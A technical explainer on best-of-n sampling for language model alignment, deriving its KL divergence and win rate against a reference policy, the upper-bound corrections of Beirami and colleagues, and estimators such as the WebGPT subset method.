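# Best-of-n sampling and related decoding methods: win rate against KL divergence from a reference policy

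## Reference policies, reward models and the KL penalty

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without changing its weights. The operator draws n responses to one prompt, scores each with a separate reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. It is the simplest of a family of decoding methods, which change only how text is generated from the model. People use these methods for alignment in the modest sense of making responses closer to what human readers want.

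As n grows, the returned response scores higher but becomes less like what the model would ordinarily have written. Researchers therefore plot the gain, usually a *win rate* (how often a judge prefers the new responses to the old ones), against the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes such curves as the customary way to compare alignment techniques.

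### A language model as a policy

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the response. The model therefore defines, for any prompt x, a distribution over complete responses y, usually written π(y|x). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treated this distribution as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response.

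The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model that supplies the samples. It has usually had some supervised fine-tuning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model they had fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The policy also includes the sampling temperature, and lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly. Ziegler's group incorporated the temperature into the reference model before any further training. The same weights at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 give different distributions, so divergence from one can't be meaningfully compared with divergence from the other.

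### From comparisons to a reward

Response quality has no standard scale. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked to give responses an absolute score, so they asked people to choose between responses instead. In the most common setup, a labeller sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

To turn such choices into numbers, most researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for paired contests. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

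P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates r. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the summarisation model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They trained it on about 65,000 comparisons to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss shrinks as the score of y_w increases relative to that of y_l.

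The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. Scores of 2 on one prompt and 5 on another therefore do not show which prompt got the better answer.

The Bradley-Terry model is also a stronger assumption than it looks. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time. The model then requires them to prefer A to C about 78 per cent of the time, but real preferences need not follow this rule. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the formula to the assumptions that every response has one true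 utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference followed a standard Gaussian instead, a 73 per cent preference would imply a utility gap of 0.62 rather than 1, and a 99 per cent preference would imply a gap of 2.3 rather than 4.6. The choice of distribution therefore changes even the relative sizes of the gaps, though not the order of the responses.

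People also disagree about which summary is better. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of a subset of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent. The reward model had its own faults, notably a bias towards longer summaries. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher in only 63 to 66 per cent of cases. It therefore helps to distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score used for selection, from the *true reward*, the quality people want. An OpenAI post on Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target) describes the reward model as a proxy objective in this sense.

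### Why win rate, and not average reward

The win rate of a policy π against another policy is the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from the other policy on the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Every policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself.

A win rate means little without a named opponent. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The judge matters just as much, because a win rate based on the reward model's scores measures only proxy reward.

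Average reward depends on the spacing of the rewards, which comparisons determine only under an assumption such as Bradley-Terry. Suppose there are three responses, worst, middle and best. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the worst or the best with equal probability. The second policy has the higher average reward (1.5 against 1) if the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, but the lower one (1.5 against 2) if they are 0, 2 and 3. Both scales put the responses in the same order, so if the judge always picks the higher response, the win rate between the two policies is 0.5 on either scale.

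Zhang and Ranganath formalize this intuition by requiring an evaluation to satisfy two conditions. When the prompt and both responses are fixed, the evaluation must increase with the probability that the evaluated response beats the other. When they vary, it must weight each case by how often that case occurs. They prove that an evaluation meets both conditions only if it is the expected value of an increasing function of the win probability. The ordinary win rate is the simplest such evaluation. Average reward also qualifies, up to a constant, but only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

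Average reward is therefore valid only under certain conditions, but win rate ignores how much better a response is. If the judge never errs, a policy whose responses are always very slightly better scores 100 per cent.

### KL divergence and the reasons to limit it

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of a new policy π from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

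the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, with responses drawn from the new policy. Published figures normally average this over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A divergence of 1 nat means that a response from the new policy is typically (in the sense of a geometric mean) e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under π as under π_ref. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if π ever produces something that π_ref could not.

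OpenAI's post explains KL divergence using a procedure that samples from the reference policy until a response lands in a chosen set. The procedure's KL divergence from the reference policy is minus the log of the set's probability, so accepting only the top 1 per cent of responses gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. In this sense, KL measures how much selection has taken place, but not whether the selection was for anything good.

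One reason to penalise a policy for drifting from the reference policy is that the reward model learned from responses of a certain kind and may be badly wrong about others. Ziegler and colleagues intended their KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. Stiennon and colleagues tested this risk by training policies with progressively weaker penalties. Labellers found that light optimisation improved the summaries but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

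The other reason is that KL serves as a proxy for lost capabilities. Beirami and colleagues say that a small divergence implies that the reference policy's abilities largely survive. The best direct evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (2025), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal fine-tuned models on new tasks by several methods and then measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic function of KL from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 in a toy image problem and 0.71 in language models. (This KL takes the expectation under the original model, the reverse of the convention above.) *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a less consistent relationship. Larger KL was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation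 was often negative. There were only six data points for each combination of model and task, so this result justifies caution but little more.

All of this evidence is about models whose weights changed. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged, and switching off the selection restores the reference policy exactly, so nothing is forgotten in Shenfeld's sense. Drift from the reference policy can still damage whatever that policy did well and the reward model does not score. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For decoding methods, this risk and the unreliability of the reward model seem to be better reasons to watch KL than forgetting is.

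### The KL-regularised objective and the tilted policy

The standard way to combine the two concerns is to look for the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The coefficient β > 0 sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, an extra nat is justified only if it raises expected reward by at least half a unit.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

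π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that π* is optimal, write r as β log exp(r/β) and gather everything under one logarithm:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β E_π [ log ( π / (π_ref exp(r/β)) ) ] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. This *tilted policy* multiplies each probability under the reference policy by an exponential in the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A large β keeps π* close to the reference policy, and as β falls towards zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability however high its reward.

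A case with two responses makes this concrete. Let the reference policy give a bad response with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2, let their rewards be 0 and 1, and let β = 0.5. The weights are 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478, and they sum to Z ≈ 2.278. Dividing by Z gives tilted probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. The KL divergence is

0.351 × log(0.351/0.8) + 0.649 × log(0.649/0.2) ≈ 0.47 nats.

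Suppose the judge always prefers the good response and a tie counts as half a win. The tilted policy wins outright when it gives the good response and the reference policy gives the bad one, which has probability 0.649 × 0.8 ≈ 0.52. The two policies give the same response with probability 0.41, so the tilted policy's win rate against the reference policy is about 0.72.

| Policy | Probability of good response | KL (nats) | Reward − 0.5 × KL | Win rate |
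|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.412 | 0.72 |
| Always the good response | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.195 | 0.90 |

Always giving the good response wins most often, but it scores slightly worse on the penalised objective than leaving the model unchanged. Whether this ranking is sensible depends entirely on β, and the preference data don't provide a value for it.

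The numbers in the example depend on the assumptions about the judge and the rewards. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, it picks the good response only 73 per cent of the time, and the same tilted policy has a win rate of 0.60. If the rewards are 0 and 2, the order is the same, but the tilted policy gives the good response with probability 0.93 and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.27 nats. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The tilted policy therefore depends on the scale of the reward, while picking the top scorer out of n samples depends only on the order.

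### Changing the draws and leaving the weights alone

The tilted policy is harder to sample from than to write down, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the policy on a small test problem by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, but this took too much computation at large divergences.

The most common way around the difficulty is to train the model. Reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called PPO, adjusts the weights until the model's own samples score well on the penalised objective. Rafailov's direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same solution with a simpler loss. Training takes a lot of compute up front, but afterwards each response requires only one sample. Stiennon and colleagues used roughly 320 GPU-days for reinforcement learning on a model with 6.7 billion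 parameters.

Decoding methods don't train the language model, but they use more computation for every response. They also suit people who cannot change the model's weights. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that adapts another company's model to its drivers' feedback and can only request samples from it. When preferences shift, the operator has to update only the reward model, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. However, sampling can only be as good as the candidates the base model generates, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls a fundamental limitation.

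A policy is a distribution over responses, so a retrained model and a best-of-64 sampler are both policies. Both can therefore be plotted on the same chart of win rate against KL divergence.

Best-of-n was first used in alignment work to measure how far a metric can be optimised before human readers stop agreeing with it. In an appendix to their 2020 summarisation paper, Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters and kept the one that scored best, either on one of their reward models or on ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. They called the technique inefficient, but liked that it was simple and unaffected by any rescaling of the score that preserves order. The same appendix gives a formula for its KL divergence, which grows roughly as log n.

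A year later, WebGPT used best-of-n sampling to produce its answers. Nakano and colleagues sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one their reward model ranked highest, as an alternative to reinforcement learning against the same reward model. With the largest model, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to the reference model's 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning.

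## Running best-of-n and computing its KL divergence and win rate

To run best-of-n, an operator needs only samples from the reference policy and a reward model that can score a finished response. For a prompt x, the steps are:

1. Choose n and fix the sampling settings, including the temperature.
2. Draw responses y₁, …, yₙ from π_ref(·|x), each independently of the others.
3. Compute the reward r(x, yᵢ) of each response.
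4. Return the response with the highest reward. If several tie, pick one of them at random.

Each returned response requires n generations and n reward-model evaluations, although the draws can run in parallel. The mathematics below holds only if the draws are independent. If the operator asks the model for sixteen different answers in a single conversation, each answer depends on the earlier ones, and the formulas for best-of-16 do not apply.

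### The distribution of the returned response

We can order all the possible responses to a prompt from lowest reward to highest and give each one a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length is its probability under π_ref. Sampling from the reference policy is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Sampling n responses means picking n points, and the highest-scoring response is the one whose segment contains the rightmost point. The rightmost point falls below u only if all n points do, which has probability uⁿ.

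Beirami and colleagues use this picture to derive the exact distribution. Let F(y|x) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y|x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The stretch for y runs from F⁻ to F, so best-of-n returns y with probability

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y|x) = F(y|x)ⁿ − F⁻(y|x)ⁿ.

Suppose a model has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With n = 4, best-of-n selects the three responses with probabilities 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.01, 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.65 and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. The worst response becomes very unlikely, but the middle one is still the most likely. If several responses have the same reward, the formula gives the tied group's total probability, and random tie-breaking divides that total among the responses in proportion to their reference probabilities.

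When every response is very improbable, each stretch is so short that Fⁿ − F⁻ⁿ is close to the derivative of uⁿ times the length of the stretch. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, therefore treat rewards as continuous and write the density as

π⁽ⁿ⁾(y|x) = n Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π_ref(y|x),

where Q(y) is the quantile of y's reward among the reference policy's own responses to x. At n = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely as before, one at the 83rd percentile keeps its old probability, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

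Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it is under the reference policy. A response must appear among the n draws to be returned, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. So if the reference policy produces some dangerous response once in a million samples, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, no matter how wrong the reward model's score for it is.

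### The two formulas

Let U be the quantile of the returned response. In the continuous case, U has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the log-ratio of the two policies at the returned response is log n + (n − 1) log U. The KL divergence is the expectation of this log-ratio, so computing it only requires the expectation of log U.

For a single uniform draw, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The largest of n uniform draws corresponds to the smallest of n such exponentials, which has mean 1/n. Hence E[log U] = −1/n, and

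KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The win rate is easier. A fresh reference response has a uniformly random quantile, so it scores below the returned response with probability U. The win rate is therefore

E[U] = ∫₀¹ u · n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

A counting argument gives the same win rate. Suppose we draw n + 1 independent responses from the reference policy, give n of them to best-of-n, and use the remaining one as the opponent. Each response is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

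Neither result depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. One way to remember the KL formula, from OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, is that best-of-n is roughly like sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log n. The true KL divergence is up to a nat lower because best-of-n is less strict. For large n, the response it returns falls outside the top 1/n about 37 per cent of the time.

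The KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the reference policy depends heavily on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that it is n − 1 − log n when the expectation is under the reference policy. At n = 16 this is 12.2 nats, against 1.84 in the usual direction. The reversed divergence grows almost linearly in n because best-of-n makes the reference policy's poor responses extremely rare.

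| n | KL formula (nats) | Win rate formula | Points of win rate per extra nat, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 30 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 8.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 0.02 |

Most of the gain in win rate comes at small n. Going from one sample to four raises the win rate by 30 points and adds 0.64 nats of KL divergence, while going from 64 samples to 60,000 raises it by only 1.5 points and adds nearly 7 nats. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, halves the chance of losing and doubles the sampling compute. The win rate flattens partly because it is capped at 100 per cent, so at 99.9 per cent it can barely rise even if the responses are still getting better.

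The logarithm also limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference policy. According to OpenAI's post, reinforcement learning in tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take around 60,000 samples per prompt. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used that many in an experiment for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but it would be impractical for serving users.

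The win rate in the table, n/(n + 1), assumes that the judge is the same reward model that selected the responses. Any other judge will usually disagree with some of the selections, so the formula is a poor predictor of human preferences. It gives 98.5 per cent for best-of-64, but WebGPT's best-of-64 answers had a win rate of only 68 per cent with human judges. The formula is still useful for checking the code, because the win rate under the selecting reward model should be close to n/(n + 1) on long responses.

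### Why both formulas are upper bounds

For several years researchers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Gao and colleagues, for example, used it to compute all their best-of-n divergences. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is in general only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is likewise only an upper bound on the win rate. The derivation above assumed a continuous distribution of rewards, but a language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, some of which may be quite likely.

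Gui and colleagues give a short proof of the KL bound. Write g(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹ for the continuous density. A response whose stretch runs from a to b has reference probability b − a and best-of-n probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and the ratio of these is the average of g over the stretch. The exact KL divergence therefore uses the average of g on each stretch, where the continuous formula uses g itself at every point. Since z log z is a convex function, Jensen's inequality says that averaging g before applying the function can only make the result smaller. Adding up the stretches gives

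KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The win rate falls short of the continuous formula for a related reason. If the opponent produces the same response, the tie counts as half a win, so a response is worth the midpoint of its stretch, (a + b)/2. But g increases with u, so the rightmost of n points tends to land in the upper part of whichever stretch it hits. The continuous formula overstates the win rate because it uses the point's exact position instead of the midpoint.

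Mroueh proves the KL bound in a different way, which also covers infinite sets of responses and ties in the reward. Both policies turn a random number into a response by the same rule, and the only difference is whether the number is a single draw or the largest of n. By the data processing inequality, applying the same rule to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The bound is exact when the rule loses no information, which requires a different reward for every response and a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function for the rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites the KL expression as an inequality.

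Beirami and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has only two responses, each with probability ½, one of which is better. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, so its probability is 2⁻ⁿ. The exact divergence is

KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

If the reference policy produces two responses with equal probability and a tie counts as half a win, the better response scores 0.75 on average against a reference sample, because it wins half the time and ties half the time. The worse response scores 0.25. Best-of-n returns the worse response only when all n samples are that response, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the win rate of best-of-n is 0.75 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

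| n | Exact KL | KL formula | Exact win rate | Win rate formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 75.0% | 98.5% |

The KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the win rate never exceeds 0.75, however large n is. The value given by the KL formula, however, grows without limit as n increases.

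Beirami and colleagues conclude that published trade-off curves that use the KL formula are conservative, because the real policy achieved its win rate with no more KL divergence from the reference policy than the plot shows. This conclusion holds only for curves whose win rate was measured.

Plotting n/(n + 1) against the KL formula gives a curve that is too favourable. At 0.69 nats, it gives a win rate of about 81 per cent, but the two-response model can't exceed 75 per cent. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this curve is never below the real one for any model or prompt.

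### When the gap is small and when it is unbounded

The size of the error depends on nε, the expected number of times the returned response appears in n draws, where ε is its probability under the reference policy. If nε is well below 1, the winner is almost always unique in its batch and the formula is accurate. If nε is well above 1, the batch contains many copies of the winner, and drawing more samples increases the formula's value but hardly changes the policy.

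Beirami and colleagues state the condition this way in their conclusion, but their theorem guarantees a small error only under a stricter condition. It bounds the gap by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent reference responses are identical. If no response has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is small only when n²δ is well below 1. In ordinary cases, this bound seems to be far larger than the actual gap. With 1,000 equally likely responses and n = 100, the bound is 19.8 nats, several times the formula's entire value of 3.6, while the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. In their plots for equally likely responses, the exact divergence follows the formula until n approaches the number of responses and then levels off. The looser condition on nε describes this much better.

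The corresponding gap for the win rate is at most (n − 1)δ/2 and never exceeds one half.

For a prompt with a finite set of responses, best-of-n returns the best response almost every time when n is large. As n grows, the KL divergence therefore approaches log(1/ε*) and the win rate approaches 1 − ε*/2, where ε* is the best response's probability under the reference policy. The KL formula keeps rising with n, so its error grows without bound, roughly like log(nε*).

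The divergence may not approach its ceiling smoothly. One of Beirami's constructed examples has five responses, where the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon settles near log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, because best-of-n usually returns the second-best response and rarely samples the best one. At n = 1,000 the exact value is 1.82 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. The best response doesn't turn up regularly until n is around 10,000, and the divergence then climbs towards 9.2 nats.

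Gui and colleagues consider the whole correction negligible in practice because a language model has a vast number of possible responses, each of them improbable. They are clearly right for long responses. A response of 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so nε is negligible for any feasible n. But the correction can matter when a model puts most of its probability on one response, as it may when it answers a factual question in a fixed sentence. The same problem arises with classification, short translations, multiple-choice answers and sampling at low temperature.

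Coarse rewards also cause this, even when every response is different. With random tie-breaking, best-of-n changes the probability of each reward level but not the relative probabilities of responses within a level, so ε should be the probability of the entire tied group. If a checker passes or fails each response, and half of the reference policy's responses pass, best-of-n behaves exactly like the two-response model. If one response in ten passes, the divergence is at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

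### Estimating the divergence on short or repetitive responses

For these cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and ε:

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] log( [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε ).

The expression comes from placing one response of probability ε at the top of the interval from 0 to 1 and treating everything below it as continuous. The top response appears in the batch with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the term with that factor is the response's exact contribution to the divergence. The other term is the integral over the continuous part, from 0 to 1 − ε.

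If ε is the probability of the best possible response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. An operator usually can't tell whether the best possible response has appeared, so the practical version sets ε to the probability of the response that best-of-n returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the resulting estimate is still an upper bound on average. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. They do prove that the estimate is never negative and never exceeds log n − (n − 1)/n, so using it instead of that formula can't increase the reported divergence.

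The log of ε is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, under the same temperature and settings that produced the samples. At n = 16, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 1.84 nats. The estimate d_n(ε) is 1.83 for ε = 0.01, 1.76 for ε = 0.1, 1.18 for ε = 0.3 and 0.11 for ε = 0.9, so it differs much from the formula only when a single response has a large share of the probability. When ε is too small for the computer to represent, d_n(ε) has already converged to the formula.

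An estimate from one batch can be far off. In the five-response example with n = 1,000, the estimate is 1.39 if the batch does not include the rare best response and 5.91 if it does. The average over many batches is 1.82, which agrees with the exact value.

Beirami and colleagues also tested the estimator on Google's instruction-tuned open model Gemma 2 9B, at temperature 1. They used four prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions: turning a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describing what a motherboard does, naming the capital of France, and giving three tips for staying healthy. On the two prompts whose responses varied least, including the one about France, the formula was loose even at n ≈ 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound.

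The test shows that the problem occurs with a real model, but not how common it is. The paper describes its prompts as cherry-picked. The reward was the response's log-likelihood under the reference policy, which favours the most probable responses and so makes ε as large as possible. The trends were similar when the reward favoured brevity instead, but short answers also tend to be probable. A reward model trained on human preferences might well favour longer and rarer responses, for which the formula would be more accurate.

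Some hosted models don't reveal token probabilities. For them, a result on a related method offers a way to bound the divergence from samples alone. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random with higher odds for higher rewards. They prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the expected value of log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. Plain best-of-n is the limiting case in which only the top scorers have any chance. If k draws tie for the top score (copies of the same response included), the entropy is log k, and the bound becomes

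KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π_ref) ≤ log n − E[log k].

The bound based on ties requires only running best-of-n several times on the prompt and counting how many draws share the top score each time. With no ties it equals log n, which is looser than the usual formula, so an evaluator should take whichever bound is smaller. With many ties it is much tighter. In the two-response model at n = 8, it gives 0.76 nats, while the usual formula gives 1.20 and the exact KL divergence is 0.67.

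### One batch of samples for every n

The KL formula needs no data, but true reward has to be measured, ideally for many values of n. The obvious method is to run best-of-n repeatedly and average the true rewards of the selected samples. This takes n samples per measurement and doesn't reuse them for other values of n.

Nakano and colleagues describe a much more efficient estimator in an appendix to the WebGPT paper. It starts with N responses to a prompt, where N is at least the largest n of interest. The responses are all scored with the proxy reward and sorted from worst to best as y₍₁₎, …, y₍N₎, and the true reward of each is measured. Every subset of n responses is a valid run of best-of-n, so the estimator takes the true reward of the response with the highest proxy reward in each subset and averages it over all such subsets.

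There is no need to list the subsets. The response with rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, n − 1) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) subsets altogether, so the estimate is

R̂ₙ = Σᵢ₌ₙᴺ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] · r_true(x, y₍ᵢ₎).

Each subset consists of n independent draws from the reference policy, so the expected true reward of its winner equals that of best-of-n. Averaging these rewards over subsets doesn't change the expectation, even though the subsets overlap, so the estimator is unbiased for every n up to N.

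Suppose N = 4 and the true rewards, in order of increasing proxy reward, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The reward model scores the last response highest, although its true reward is only the third highest.

| n | Weights on the four responses | Estimated true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

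The same four responses give the whole curve, which peaks at n = 2 and then declines. Real evaluations average such curves over many prompts. For large N the binomial coefficients overflow, but the weights can be computed without them, starting from the highest-ranked response. Its weight is n/N, and multiplying the weight at rank i by (i − n)/(i − 1) gives the weight at rank i − 1.

The same weights also work for the win rate against the reference policy if we replace each response's true reward with 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether the judge scores it as a win, tie or loss against a separately drawn reference response.

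The estimates are less reliable when n is close to N. At n = N, each estimate uses only one response per prompt, so it is sensible to draw several times as many samples per prompt as the largest n under study. Estimates for neighbouring values of n also share most of their data, which makes the curve look smoother than the evidence justifies. Error bars should reflect the variation between prompts, which can be estimated by resampling the prompts.

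The estimate is also unbiased only for the score used in place of the true reward. Nakano and colleagues used a validation reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, instead of human judgments. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to overestimate quality at larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too.

### What to report

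An evaluator should always state n, the sampling temperature and the rule for ties, so that a reader can reconstruct the policy. The evaluator should also report log n − (n − 1)/n alongside n, labelled as an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over any set of prompts. It assumes a single selection among complete responses, and selecting block by block can multiply the bound by the number of blocks.

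The bound is enough when responses are long and varied. When responses are short or repetitive, or rewards are coarse, the report should add the average of d_n(ε) over prompts, or the bound based on ties if token probabilities aren't available. Counting how often the winning response, or its exact score, occurs more than once in its batch is a quick way to tell which case applies. If a dataset mixes factual questions with essay prompts, separate figures for each are more informative than one average, because the divergence may be close to zero on the questions and close to the bound on the essays.

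The reported win rate should be measured, with the judge named, and n/(n + 1) should appear only as the upper bound under the reward model used for selection. These results can be compared fairly across values of n for the same reference policy. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have done, since in their experiments reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

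## How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade-off

Best-of-2 wins 66.7 per cent of comparisons with the reference policy at a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. Gui and colleagues derived the highest win rate that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, and best-of-n is less than one percentage point below it. Their calculation assumes that the reward model used for selection is also the judge.

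### The policy with the highest win rate

A response whose reward is at quantile Q(y) of the reference policy's own responses beats a fresh one with probability Q(y). The win rate of any policy π is the average of this chance over the responses that π produces:

W(π) = E_{y∼π} [ Q(y) ].

Beirami and colleagues call this quantile the *calibrated reward*. If responses can tie, the midpoint of y's part of the interval from 0 to 1 replaces Q(y).

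Maximising the win rate at a fixed KL divergence is therefore the KL-regularised problem with Q in place of the raw reward. The solution is again a tilted policy,

π_c(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(c Q(y)) / Z, with Z = (e^c − 1)/c,

where c = 1/β sets the strength of the tilt. The normaliser Z is now easy to compute, because under the reference policy Q is uniform between 0 and 1 when rewards are continuous. For the same reason, the win rate and KL divergence depend only on c:

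W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = cW − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

As c rises from zero, the win rate rises from 0.5 towards 1. The slope of the curve at any point is 1/c, so each further nat of KL divergence raises the win rate by less than the one before.

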